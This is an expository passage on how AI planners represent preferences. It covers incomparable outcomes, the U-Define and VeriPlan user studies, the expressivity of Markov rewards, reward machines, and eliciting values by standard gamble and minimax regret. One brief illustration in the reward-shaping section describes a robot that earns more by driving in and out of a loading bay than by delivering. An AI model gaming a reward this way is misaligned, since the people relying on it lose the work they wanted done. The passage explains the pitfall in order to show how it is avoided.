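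The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from incomparability. Suppose a clinic manager can't choose between medicine at noon without linen and medicine at one o'clock with linen. The designer then adds a small benefit, such as a box of gloves, to the noon delivery. If the manager was indifferent, the noon delivery with gloves must now be better than the one o'clock delivery, because it improves on an equally good outcome. If the manager would like the gloves but still can't choose, the original outcomes were incomparable.

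The test only works if the manager prefers the version with gloves to the version without, so the designer should ask about that too. It also can't show why the outcomes are incomparable. Siler and Cox point out that a gap in the ranking may mean that the person has no preference, or only that the planner has no information about their preference. If the person has no preference, the planner can pick either outcome, but otherwise it may pick one that the person would have rejected.

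Treating incomparable outcomes as equal can leave a planner with a worse plan after it revises. Suppose a planner intends to deliver medicine at noon with the gloves. It switches to the one o'clock delivery, which it counts as equally good. It then switches to delivering medicine at noon without the gloves, which it counts as equal to the one o'clock delivery, and so loses the gloves and gains nothing. A planner can avoid this by switching only to a plan that ranks strictly higher than its current one.

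### What to return when several plans are undominated

A planner with an incomplete ranking may end up with several plans, none of which is ranked above the others. It can pick one arbitrarily, show them all to a person, or use another rule to choose.

Siler and Cox favor returning one plan for each undominated set of goals and asking the person to clarify. They tested how quickly extra preferences shorten the list in ten simulated delivery problems, where a truck had ten packages but only 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the fuel needed to deliver them all. With a complete ranking of the packages, only one set of deliveries was best. As the researchers removed comparisons from the ranking at random, the number of undominated sets rose roughly linearly. Each comparison therefore removed only a few candidates on average, and a person who gives two or three may still face a long list. A planner might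 need fewer answers if, instead of using random comparisons, it asked about the differences between the remaining candidates.

Listing every undominated plan is often impractical when outcomes are uncertain. Rahmani and colleagues simulate a robot bee that pollinates a garden on a limited battery, while rain and a bird interrupt its work. The owner most wants the bee to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst outcome is no tulips and at most one other kind. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds without starting with tulips both rank in between, but the owner hasn't compared them with each other.

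The researchers gave the planner 100 random sets of weights and obtained 100 undominated policies, or rules for acting in each situation. The policies differ widely. One is almost certain to achieve "two kinds, not starting with tulips", while another has a 0.24 chance of the favorite outcome and a 0.74 chance of "only tulips". The best and worst outcomes hardly help the owner choose between them, so the choice depends almost entirely on the two outcomes in the middle. Each set of weights selects a policy, but because the weights were random, they don't reflect what the owner wants.

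If a robot might lose contact with the person who could answer, the designer should settle the final rule in advance, for instance by naming a default plan.

### Hard and soft rules in plain language

Few people at a clinic can write any of these notations. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets people type rules in ordinary language and mark each as hard or soft. A language model drafts three plans. Another translates the hard rules into temporal logic, and a program called a model checker examines every state of each plan for violations. For the soft rules, a language model rates each plan from one to five stars and explains the rating. The user can then change the rules and try again.

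In the first of two studies, 12 people each planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner. Everyone used four versions of the system in random order: the full one, one with only soft rules, one with only hard rules, and one with neither. The table shows how the full version compared with the other three.

| Compared with | Ratings of the full version | Rounds of fixing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of rule | higher for performance (p = .0037), usefulness (p = .0003) and satisfaction (p = .0052) | fewer (p < .0001) |
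| Hard rules only | higher for usefulness (p = .0074) and satisfaction (p = .0413) | more (p = .0008) |
| Soft rules only | no significant difference | fewer (p = .0176) |

Most participants wrote the hard rules first and used soft ones for the details. Five turned a soft rule into a hard one when a plan broke it. Participants experimented less when they had only hard rules, partly because each check took about three minutes. They forgave a broken soft rule, but a single broken hard rule could ruin their confidence in the system.

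The ratings reflect people's impressions of the plans, and the study didn't independently measure whether the plans were better. With only 12 participants, hard rules may still improve the ratings even though the combined version didn't differ significantly from the soft-only version. The evidence that combining hard and soft rules improves ratings is therefore stronger when the comparison is with hard rules alone than with soft rules alone.

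In the second study, six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, used the system. They relied mainly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules, such as a $3,500 budget limit or a permit that takes a month, didn't fit the system's temporal logic. They also struggled to remember and type in all the rules they normally follow without thinking.

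Translation was another weak point. Lee and colleagues compared 36 translated rules with versions they had written by hand, and found an average text similarity of 83 per cent. That figure doesn't show how many rules kept their meaning. "Give the cook a snack during the cooking" became "give a snack at some point", which looks similar but permits a snack the day before. The system translates each rule back into ordinary language for the user to confirm, so a careful user can catch such errors.

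The system still shows plans that break hard rules, and it sorts the three plans by how many hard rules each one breaks. A rule about a child's medication therefore counts the same as a rule about a photograph. For the clinic, marking punctual medicine as hard and punctual linen as soft would make Plan B acceptable, but these labels can't express the 0.95 or the risk that Plan A delivers nothing.

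Lee and colleagues say they chose labels because numeric weights confuse users. Their evidence includes *VeriPlan* (2025), an earlier system from the same group in which users set the strictness of each rule with a slider from 0 to 100 per cent. In its user study, four of the 12 participants found the effect of the percentages unclear. But participants also rated the system more useful with the sliders than without them (p = .047), and seven found the sliders particularly useful for tasks such as scheduling.

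The confusion is understandable, because a lower percentage in *VeriPlan* made the checker less likely to test a rule, so 70 per cent did not mean that a rule was 70 per cent as important as another. Six participants raised the slider for rules that the language model kept breaking and lowered it for rules it already followed. Their numbers partly reflected how difficult each rule was for the model, so a planner that treated them as measures of importance would get the preferences wrong. The study shows a problem with one kind of number. Neither study compared sliders directly with hard and soft labels, or tried a number with a concrete meaning, such as how many litres of fuel it is worth using to deliver linen on time.

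The notations differ mainly in who decides the value of the outcomes in between, and when:

| Notation | What it can say | What it asks of the designer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL3 preferences | Which conditions a plan may miss, and at what price | A penalty for each condition and a rate for each cost | Sets a value for combinations that nobody considered |
| Net benefit | Whether a goal is worth its cost | A value for each goal in the same unit as cost | Gives up on a goal if its value is too low |
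| Strict priorities | Which goal always comes first | Only an order | Pays any price for a tiny gain in probability |
| GUBS | Every success beats every failure, but risk and cost still trade off | A bonus and a bounded cost function | Nearly ignores further cost once spending is high |
| Conditional preference network | Preferences that depend on circumstances | A small table for each attribute | Cannot weigh one attribute against another |
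| Partial order | That some pairs have no ranking | Only the comparisons people are sure of | May leave many undominated plans |
| Hard and soft labels | What is essential and what is merely desirable | One label for each rule | Cannot say how much a soft rule matters, or which hard rule to break first |

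## What rewards paid step by step can and cannot rank

Most of the notations so far score a finished plan. A *reward function* instead pays the planner a number at each step, and the planner tries to collect the largest total. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error, relies on reward functions almost everywhere. The function looks at the current state $s$ and the chosen action $a$ and returns a number $R(s,a)$. The value of an outcome is the sum of these numbers, usually discounted:

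$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The planner prefers the plan with the highest expected sum of rewards, so the reward function ranks plans as a utility function does. For the clinic, without discounting, the designer could assign a reward of 0.80 for handing over the medicine by noon, 0.20 for handing over the linen by noon, and 0.15 for handing over the linen between noon and 1 p.m. Medicine on time with linen at 12:30 then totals 0.95, as the clinic wants. The state must include the time of day, because otherwise the reward could not differ between linen handed over at noon and at 12:30.

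A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action or, in some definitions, on the next state as well. Such a reward can depend on past events only through their effects on the current state. This is often enough. For the truck that had to be both loaded and fuelled, loading changes the state, so the function can give a reward of 1 when a loaded, fuelled truck sets off. The restriction also saves a great deal of computing, because the planner can work out the value of each state once, whatever route led there.

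### Payments for progress

Different reward functions can encode the same ranking. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare this to two sentences with the same meaning. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies which preferences it stands for.

Designers use this freedom to guide a learning planner with small payments along the way. Suppose that the designer pays 0.1 each time the robot enters the loading bay. The robot may then earn more by driving in and out of the bay all day than by delivering anything. Abel and Ho cite a result from 1999 by Andrew Ng and colleagues about which payments are safe. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a plan of $n$ steps, almost everything cancels:

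$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every plan ends in a state with a potential of 0, the potential-based rewards add the same constant to every plan's total, so the ranking doesn't change. Without discounting, these rewards are +0.1 for entering the bay and -0.1 for leaving it.

### Two doses of the same brand

Some rankings have no Markov reward. In a hypothetical example, a robot gives a patient one dose of medicine in the morning and one in the evening. Brands a and b both work, but mixing them makes the patient ill, so the designer wants to rank aa and bb above ab and ba. The state records only whether it is morning or evening.

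Write $m_a$ and $m_b$ for the rewards for giving each brand in the morning, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the evening. Then

$$G(aa) + G(bb) = (m_a + e_a) + (m_b + e_b) = (m_a + e_b) + (m_b + e_a) = G(ab) + G(ba)$$

For any choice of the four rewards, the totals for aa and bb have the same sum as the totals for ab and ba. So aa and bb can't both have higher totals than ab and ba. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both evening rewards by the same factor.

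A sum of rewards assumes additive independence between steps, but here the value of the evening dose depends on the morning one.

A designer who only needs one good plan may not notice the problem, because rewarding brand a at both times makes the robot choose aa, the best plan. But any step-by-step reward that ranks aa above both mixtures must have $m_a > m_b$ and $e_a > e_b$, which puts bb last. If the pharmacy runs out of brand a one morning and the patient gets b, the robot will still give a in the evening, even though giving b again would be better.

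### Which tasks have a reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask how far this problem extends. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Bob's policy picks one action for each state. Alice's task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set should earn more than every policy outside it.
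- A partial order over policies, which might separate excellent, good and bad policies and leave others uncompared.
- A partial order over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. An example is "reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least reach the subgoal in under 20".

For each form, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward. Their main example is the two-dose problem with good and bad swapped, so that the learner should choose each action exactly once. No Markov reward expresses this task, whatever the discount factor and however the actions lead from one state to another. Another example is a robot on a grid that should pick any one direction and always move that way. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others.

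The result also depends on whether Alice requires all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose that anything except bb is acceptable. A reward of 1 for each a gives aa a total of 2, ab and ba 1 each, and bb 0, so bb comes last. But if Alice insists that aa, ab and ba be equally good, a must earn the same reward as b in the morning, and likewise in the evening, so bb ties with the other three.

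Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. Linear programming then finds the rewards that maximize the margin between acceptable and unacceptable policies. If the largest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

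To save work, the algorithm compares acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from them in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but two acceptable ones have at most 16 neighbours. These comparisons are enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one. If the acceptable policies are better than their neighbours, a series that starts from an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set, so the optimal policy is acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must include a neighbour before it reaches the set, so the unacceptable policy can't be better than that neighbour.

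The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the description of the task may be enormous. With ten states and three actions, there are already 59,049 policies to order. The algorithm also requires that any number can be used as a reward. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, finding a reward for an order over policies becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions. In the first, action a keeps the robot in its current room and b moves it to the other room. In the second, these effects are reversed. The robot should choose a in room 1 and b in room 2, which leads it to stay in room 1 in the first environment and in room 2 in the second. No single reward for being in a room therefore suits both. The example depends on rewards that ignore actions,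 since rewarding the two desired actions directly works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards, but they don't prove it.

They also tested how common the failures are by running the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew more different from one another, as in the two-dose problem, where aa and bb have nothing in common. Requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good also caused many more failures. Because the tasks were random, the experiment shows that failures aren't confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't show how often a designer would meet one.

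In a second experiment, a learner had to cross a small grid to a goal without entering a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and compared a reward from their algorithm with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Over 50 runs, the learner quickly found an acceptable policy with the algorithm's reward but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual one. The usual reward reflects a different attitude to the fire, so this result doesn't make it faulty.

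### When a reward is enough

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what preferences have to be like for this to be true. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

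| Condition | What it requires | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Someone who finds some outcomes incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Hardly anyone |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Someone who sets a limit on an average |
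| Continuity | Some lottery between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Someone who thinks an outcome is infinitely bad |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step may shrink the differences between what follows but not reverse them | Someone who wants two doses of the same brand |

The first four are the classical conditions for a utility function. They already guarantee a reward of some kind, because the designer can set each step's reward to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

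The fifth condition removes this need. For a step $t$ followed by either history $A$ or history $B$, it says that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, so the utility of a history is a payment for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The payment depends only on that step, which makes it a Markov reward. When $\gamma(t)$ is 0, nothing after the step counts, as when a game ends.

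The two-dose preference breaks this condition. After $a$ in the morning, $a$ is better than $b$ in the evening, so $u(a) - u(b)$ must be positive, but after $b$ in the morning it must be negative. Even a discount that varies from step to step can't satisfy both requirements.

Bowling and colleagues give this reply to Abel's main counterexample. It explains why the reward fails, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the preference, which a doctor would hold for a good reason. Their reply to another of Abel's examples is more convincing. In that example, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the planner never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so a ranking of outcomes gives no reason to prefer either one.

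Independence is easier to dispute than it looks. Bowling and colleagues say that it once made people sceptical of the whole theory, and they show that limits on averages violate it. Suppose that average fuel use must not exceed 50 litres. Plan A is worth 10 but uses 60 litres, so the designer prefers Plan B, which is worth 5 and uses 40. Now mix each plan equally with Plan C, which is worth 1 and uses 20 litres. The mixture with A averages 40 litres and is worth 5.5, while the mixture with B averages 30 litres and is worth 3. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the mixture with A, which violates independence. A clinic with a monthly fuel allowance might well have such preferences.

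Recent work treats the conditions as design choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies Independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the planner's own random choices. Under the usual conditions, tossing a coin between two plans is never better than taking the better plan. Under the narrower condition, a planner can value acting unpredictably, and the paper still derives a reward and a discount from the remaining preferences.

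### Giving the planner a memory

The simplest way to fix the two-dose problem is to add the morning's brand to the state. There are then two evening states, one for each brand, and the designer can set the evening reward to 1 for a after a, 0.9 for b after b, and 0.3 when the brands differ. If the pharmacy runs out of a in the morning, the robot now gives b in the evening.

Adding one yes-or-no fact to the state only doubles the number of states, but adding 20 multiplies it by more than a million. Tracking progress towards the 100-ton target in whole tons multiplies it by 101. Recording the full history increases it far more. With ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of 20 steps, and a planner that learns by trial and error would almost never encounter the same one twice.

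A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps only the memory that the preference needs. It is a small diagram of states that the designer writes separately from the model of the world. Events move the machine from one state to another, and each move pays a reward:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose yet | Gives a | Had a | 0 |
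| No dose yet | Gives b | Had b | 0 |
| Had a | Gives a | Finished | 1 |
| Had a | Gives b | Finished | 0.3 |
| Had b | Gives b | Finished | 0.9 |
| Had b | Gives a | Finished | 0.3 |

The planner combines the state of the world and the state of the machine into one state, which makes the reward Markov again. Rules in temporal logic, such as "keep the vaccine cold until it reaches the clinic", can be turned into such machines.

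The number of combined states is the number of world states times the number of machine states, and the machine's memory is finite. Abel and Ho put such machines in the same class of expressiveness as regular expressions, a notation for patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Such a machine could not check that a patient has had equal numbers of doses of each brand over a stay of unlimited length, because it would have to count without limit.

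The planner also has to observe the machine's state. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the planner does, so a supervisor could track the brands and reward the robot accordingly. But if the pharmacy chooses the morning brand at random and the robot can't tell which it was, the robot will mix the brands half the time whatever it does in the evening.

Choosing which history to keep in the state is therefore an important part of the design. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which a planner can evaluate preferences one step at a time, even if they depend on the entire history. It then uses this result to reduce how much history the state must contain.

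Memory also helps with attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe a planner that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but the planner can follow it only if it remembers the first number. If the state includes that number, a reward can make this policy optimal. It still can't reproduce the variance penalty's order over all lotteries, because the penalty also violates Independence.

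*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops this idea by adding a running record of past rewards, called a stock, to the state. According to Abel and Ho, this makes it possible to pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range.

### Several reward signals

Another repair keeps the small state and uses more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each signal a minimum total and accepts a policy only if it reaches all the minimums. For the two doses, let the first signal pay 1 for b in the morning and −1 for b in the evening, let the second pay the exact opposite, and set both minimums at 0:

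| Doses | First signal | Second signal | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | yes |
| ab | −1 | 1 | no |
| ba | 1 | −1 | no |
| bb | 0 | 0 | yes |

Miura proves that this method can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones if none of them involve random choices and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The method may need as many signals as there are unacceptable policies, though one signal can often exclude several. Miura doesn't give an algorithm for finding the signals.

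The minimums can fail when a policy chooses at random. A robot that tosses a coin each day to choose between ab and ba averages 0 on both signals, so it meets the minimums even though it mixes the brands every day. The minimums also sort policies into only two groups, as a goal does, so intermediate outcomes again lose their values.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, combine several signals by strict priority. They give up Continuity and suppose that one outcome, such as a fatal accident, is so bad that no benefit justifies any chance of it. No single utility function can represent this for all lotteries, but a pair of numbers can. The planner first compares the chances of avoiding the accident, and compares the expected rewards only if those chances are equal.

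If a planner gives one reward signal strict priority over another and discounts both, one policy without random choices is best from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards. If the planner must instead keep averages within limits, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random and may depend on where the planner starts. Strict priorities allow no trade-off between the signals, however, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

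They also point out that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If the chances of an accident under any two policies are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and expected rewards differ by at most 100, any accident penalty above 10,000 ranks policies the same way as giving strict priority to avoiding accidents. In a new environment where the chances can differ by as little as 0.001, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000.

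## Asking people what intermediate outcomes are worth

Penalties, weights and rewards need numbers, which have to come from someone who knows what the outcomes are worth. *Elicitation* means getting these numbers through questions, choices or reactions to examples.

Asking about every outcome is impractical even for the tomato warehouse. If it can receive nothing, five tons or ten tons at each of its 17 hourly points, there are $3^{17} = 129{,}140{,}163$ possible outcomes, and a manager who valued one every second would need about four years. If the hours are additively independent and the manager's preferences about amounts don't change during the day, 17 numbers are enough. Sixteen are weights for the hours, and the 17th weight follows from them because the weights add up to 1. The other number is the value of five tons, on a scale where nothing is 0 and ten tons is 1.

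### The standard gamble

The classic way to value an intermediate outcome is the *standard gamble*, the method used to place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in value. The person compares getting the intermediate outcome for certain with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the intermediate outcome's value $v$ is the chance of the best outcome at which the person finds the two options equally good.

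For the clinic, the certain option is medicine on time with late linen, and the lottery gives either full success or no delivery. Few people can name the exact chance of full success at which they would be indifferent, but most can choose between the two options, and each choice narrows the range. If the clinic manager takes the certain option when the chance of full success is 0.9 but prefers the lottery at 0.98, then $v$ lies between 0.9 and 0.98. Each question about the midpoint halves the range, so seven questions narrow it from the whole scale to less than 0.01.

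Sometimes an outcome turns out to be worse than the one assumed to be worst. For example, the manager might prefer no medicine to medicine that has spoiled without anyone noticing. The designer can then ask the manager to choose between no delivery for certain and a lottery between full success and spoiled medicine. If the manager is indifferent when the chance of full success is 0.2, the value $x$ of spoiled medicine satisfies $0 = 0.2 + 0.8x$, so $x = -0.25$.

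Health services use the same method to compare treatments. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year of full health as 1, death as 0 and conditions worse than death as negative. The values between 0 and 1 come from asking people about lotteries between full health and death. A treatment that gives someone ten years at 0.7 provides 7 quality-adjusted years. If it costs $35,000, that is $5,000 per quality-adjusted year, but if people value those years at only 0.5 each, it is $7,000. A health service with a limit of $6,000 per quality-adjusted year would pay for the treatment at 0.7 but not at 0.5.

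### From answers to a curve

Haddawy and Hanks ask what certain amount of tomatoes is as good as a gamble with even odds, and the answers in their example lie on a straight line. Suppose a more cautious manager finds 1.5 tons for certain as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing, and 0.6 tons for certain as good as an even chance of 1.5 tons or nothing. If four tons is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, then 1.5 tons is worth 0.5 and 0.6 tons is worth 0.25. Joining these points with straight lines gives about 0.36 for one ton and 0.60 for two.

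This curve affects how the planner spreads deliveries over time as well as its attitude to risk. Before multiplying by the first minute's weight, two tons in that minute score 0.60, while one ton in each of the first two minutes scores about 0.71, even after the small deduction for lateness. The planner will therefore split its loads, although the manager may only have meant that an empty warehouse would be a disaster. A weighted sum over time can't distinguish caution about risk from a preference for spread-out deliveries. The designer should ask whether split loads are better, and if they aren't, the minutes are not additively independent.

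The weights for the minutes come from questions about very small chances. The person compares getting 0.1 tons in just the first minute with a lottery that yields either 0.1 tons in all 40 minutes or nothing. The answer is a chance of 2/41, or about 4.9 per cent. The weights of neighbouring minutes differ by far too little for anyone to judge, so it makes sense to ask about a few minutes and fit a line.

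The fitted line can magnify small errors in a person's answer. If 40 weights fall along a straight line and add up to 1, the first and last must add up to 0.05. An answer of 4 per cent for the first minute therefore leaves 1 per cent for the last, while an answer of 5 per cent leaves nothing. Asking about the last minute too would show whether the person intends this.

Lotteries over impossible outcomes can also distort the weights. Suppose the warehouse that has no use for more than 100 tons gets the same value from a useful ton at any hour. To find the weight of 8 a.m., the designer asks the manager to choose between ten tons at 8 a.m. for certain and a lottery that gives either ten tons at every hour or nothing. A manager who counts only the 100 useful tons in the lottery will be indifferent when the chance of winning them is 1/10. If the manager gives the same answer for every hour, the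 weights add up to 1.7 instead of 1.

With five tons an hour instead of ten, every outcome is possible. The manager should then answer 5/85, or 1/17, for each hour, and the weights add up to 1. Adding up the weights is an easy way to check whether the person and the designer had the same outcomes in mind.

### When the wording changes the answer

People often give extra weight to certainty. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80 per cent of participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances by four, 65 per cent preferred a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. On a scale where receiving nothing is worth 0 and receiving 4,000 pounds is worth 1, the first choice implies that 3,000 pounds is worth more than 0.8, and the second implies that it is worth less.

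This *certainty effect* matters for the standard gamble, which always compares a sure thing with a lottery. A designer can check for it by making both options uncertain. Suppose the clinic manager is indifferent between late linen for certain and a 0.95 chance of full success. The designer then asks the manager to compare a 0.5 chance of late linen with a chance $q$ of full success, with nothing otherwise in either case. If late linen is worth 0.95, the manager should be indifferent at $q = 0.475$. If the manager is instead indifferent at $q = 0.44$, late linen is worth only 0.88.

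The two answers lead to different plans, since Plan B is better than Plan A only if late linen is worth more than 0.9. According to expected utility theory, at least one of the answers must be a mistake. But Plan B offers certainty, and the manager may value being able to tell patients exactly what will arrive. If so, the designer left out an attribute that belongs in the ranking.

Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses also changes people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain program. A different group read that 400 people would die under the first program, the same result, and only 22 per cent chose it. A designer can ask about Plan A in both ways, describing it as succeeding nine times in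 ten and as leaving the clinic without medicine once in ten deliveries. If the answers differ, the size of the difference roughly indicates how unreliable they are.

The answer also depends on whom the designer asks. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of blindness, which many sighted people consider very bad because they imagine having to relearn how to deal with the world. If a health service uses the low value these people give to a year of blindness, it treats the lives of blind people as worth less. The textbook mentions proposals to measure outcomes from each person's own starting point. This would help with the problem but wouldn't settle how to combine conflicting answers.

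### Preferences that form during planning

The standard gamble assumes the person already has a preference and only needs help expressing it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, found that this is often untrue of travellers. They interviewed eight frequent travellers about recent trips, watched them try the AI planning tools Gemini and Tripadvisor, and interviewed nine travel agents about how they work with clients.

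Travellers often discovered what they wanted by looking at examples. One who wanted a child-friendly restaurant rejected a candidate after reading a review that called it extremely noisy. Another knew what sort of hotel she liked but couldn't translate it into search terms, so she preferred to browse. A third chose "nature" from Tripadvisor's list of interests and then disliked the suggestions, perhaps because the category included beaches. The professionals who tested U-Define had a related difficulty. They couldn't recall all the rules they normally followed.

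The travel agents rarely relied on direct questions alone. Several sent out forms, which clients often ignored or left incomplete. One agent asked clients about their most memorable trip. If they described a meal in Paris, she concluded food mattered to them. Another asked people who liked hiking whether they meant paved paths or mountain trails. Sun and colleagues identify 11 such activities, including discovering preferences, checking for conflicts and deliberately leaving some decisions until the trip.

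Examples can also narrow a person's view too early. One traveller noticed that Gemini's short list of recommendations left out a famous zoo that he had found through an ordinary search. If he had used only Gemini, he would not have known the zoo was an option.

The study's travellers were a convenience sample, and each tried a tool for only about half an hour. The sessions took place in the summer of 2024, so today's tools may behave differently. The interviews are still good evidence that people refine their wishes while planning, because both travellers and agents described this happening in their ordinary planning.

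### Whether there is a preference to find

These findings support a serious objection to elicitation. If people form their preferences while answering, a standard gamble may create the number it is meant to measure. Different wording or a different order of questions would have produced a different number, and the designer would have no reason to treat either as the person's true preference. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because each might shift the preference again.

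One reply is that people's uncertainty usually has limits. The clinic manager may be undecided whether late linen is worth 0.88 or 0.95 but quite sure that it is worth more than 0.6. The designer can keep this range and look for a plan that does well throughout it. The objection then applies to false precision, but much of the ranking still holds.

Another reply is that some ways of forming a preference are better than others. A manager who has seen the delivery schedule and asked the nurses what they need at noon has better grounds for an answer than one who is hearing about a lottery for the first time. Elicitation can help people think through a choice, as the travel agents do. But whoever selects the examples influences the result.

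Choosing between plans implies a number even if nobody is asked for one. Choosing Plan A over Plan B, for example, treats late linen as worth no more than 0.9. *Foundations of Computational Agents* makes this argument about earthquake-proofing schools, where officials are reluctant to trade money against children's lives. According to the textbook, decision makers who avoid an explicit trade-off tend to undervalue the children's lives. This is a good argument for stating the number openly, but it doesn't show that a particular elicited number is right.

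The objection is therefore strongest when a designer treats one answer as a precise measurement, and much weaker when the designer asks in several ways, keeps the range of answers and shows the person which plan follows from it.

### Asking only what the choice turns on

Suppose the manager is sure that late linen is worth between 0.6 and 0.95 but can't be more exact. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.9 regardless of that value, while Plan B's expected utility equals it. A plan's *regret* is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best available plan, given the true value of late linen.

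| True value of late linen | Plan A | Plan B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Plan A's greatest possible regret is 0.05 and Plan B's is 0.3. The *minimax regret* rule selects the plan whose greatest regret is smallest, so it selects A.

If the manager has time for only one question, the designer should ask whether late linen is worth more than 0.9. Learning whether it is worth 0.7 or 0.8 wouldn't change the choice of plan, since A is better in both cases. The first question is also easy to ask, because the designer can describe the two plans and the manager can answer by picking one.

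Even that question may not be worth asking. If every value between 0.6 and 0.95 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 7 chance that B is better, and in those cases it is better by 0.025 on average. Asking would therefore improve the result by an average of only about 0.004 per delivery. That hardly justifies interrupting a nurse for a single trip, though it might for a delivery that happens every day. If Plan C is available, with its 0.97 chance of full success, the question is unnecessary because C beats B throughout the range and always beats A.

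When many values are unknown, a program can apply the same idea repeatedly. It finds the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, works out which possible values cause that regret, and asks about one of them. It stops when the remaining regret is too small to matter.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on the ends of the range. If the manager raises the lower limit from 0.6 to 0.87, B's greatest regret falls to 0.03 and the rule switches to B, even if the manager always thought values below 0.87 were very unlikely. A designer who knows how likely the values are can instead choose the plan with the best average, and keep minimax regret for cases where only the limits are known.

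### Offering a varied set of plans

A planner can also handle partly known preferences by finding several good plans and letting the person choose. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) ask which plans to offer when the list has to be short.

In one version of the problem, the planner knows which attributes matter but not how much. Their example has seven plans that differ in time and cost. The person wants to minimise $w \times \text{time} + (1-w) \times \text{cost}$, where the weight $w$ is unknown. Comparing the plans' scores shows when each one is best:

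| Plan | Time | Cost | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | never |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | never |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | never |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | never |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | below 0.67 |

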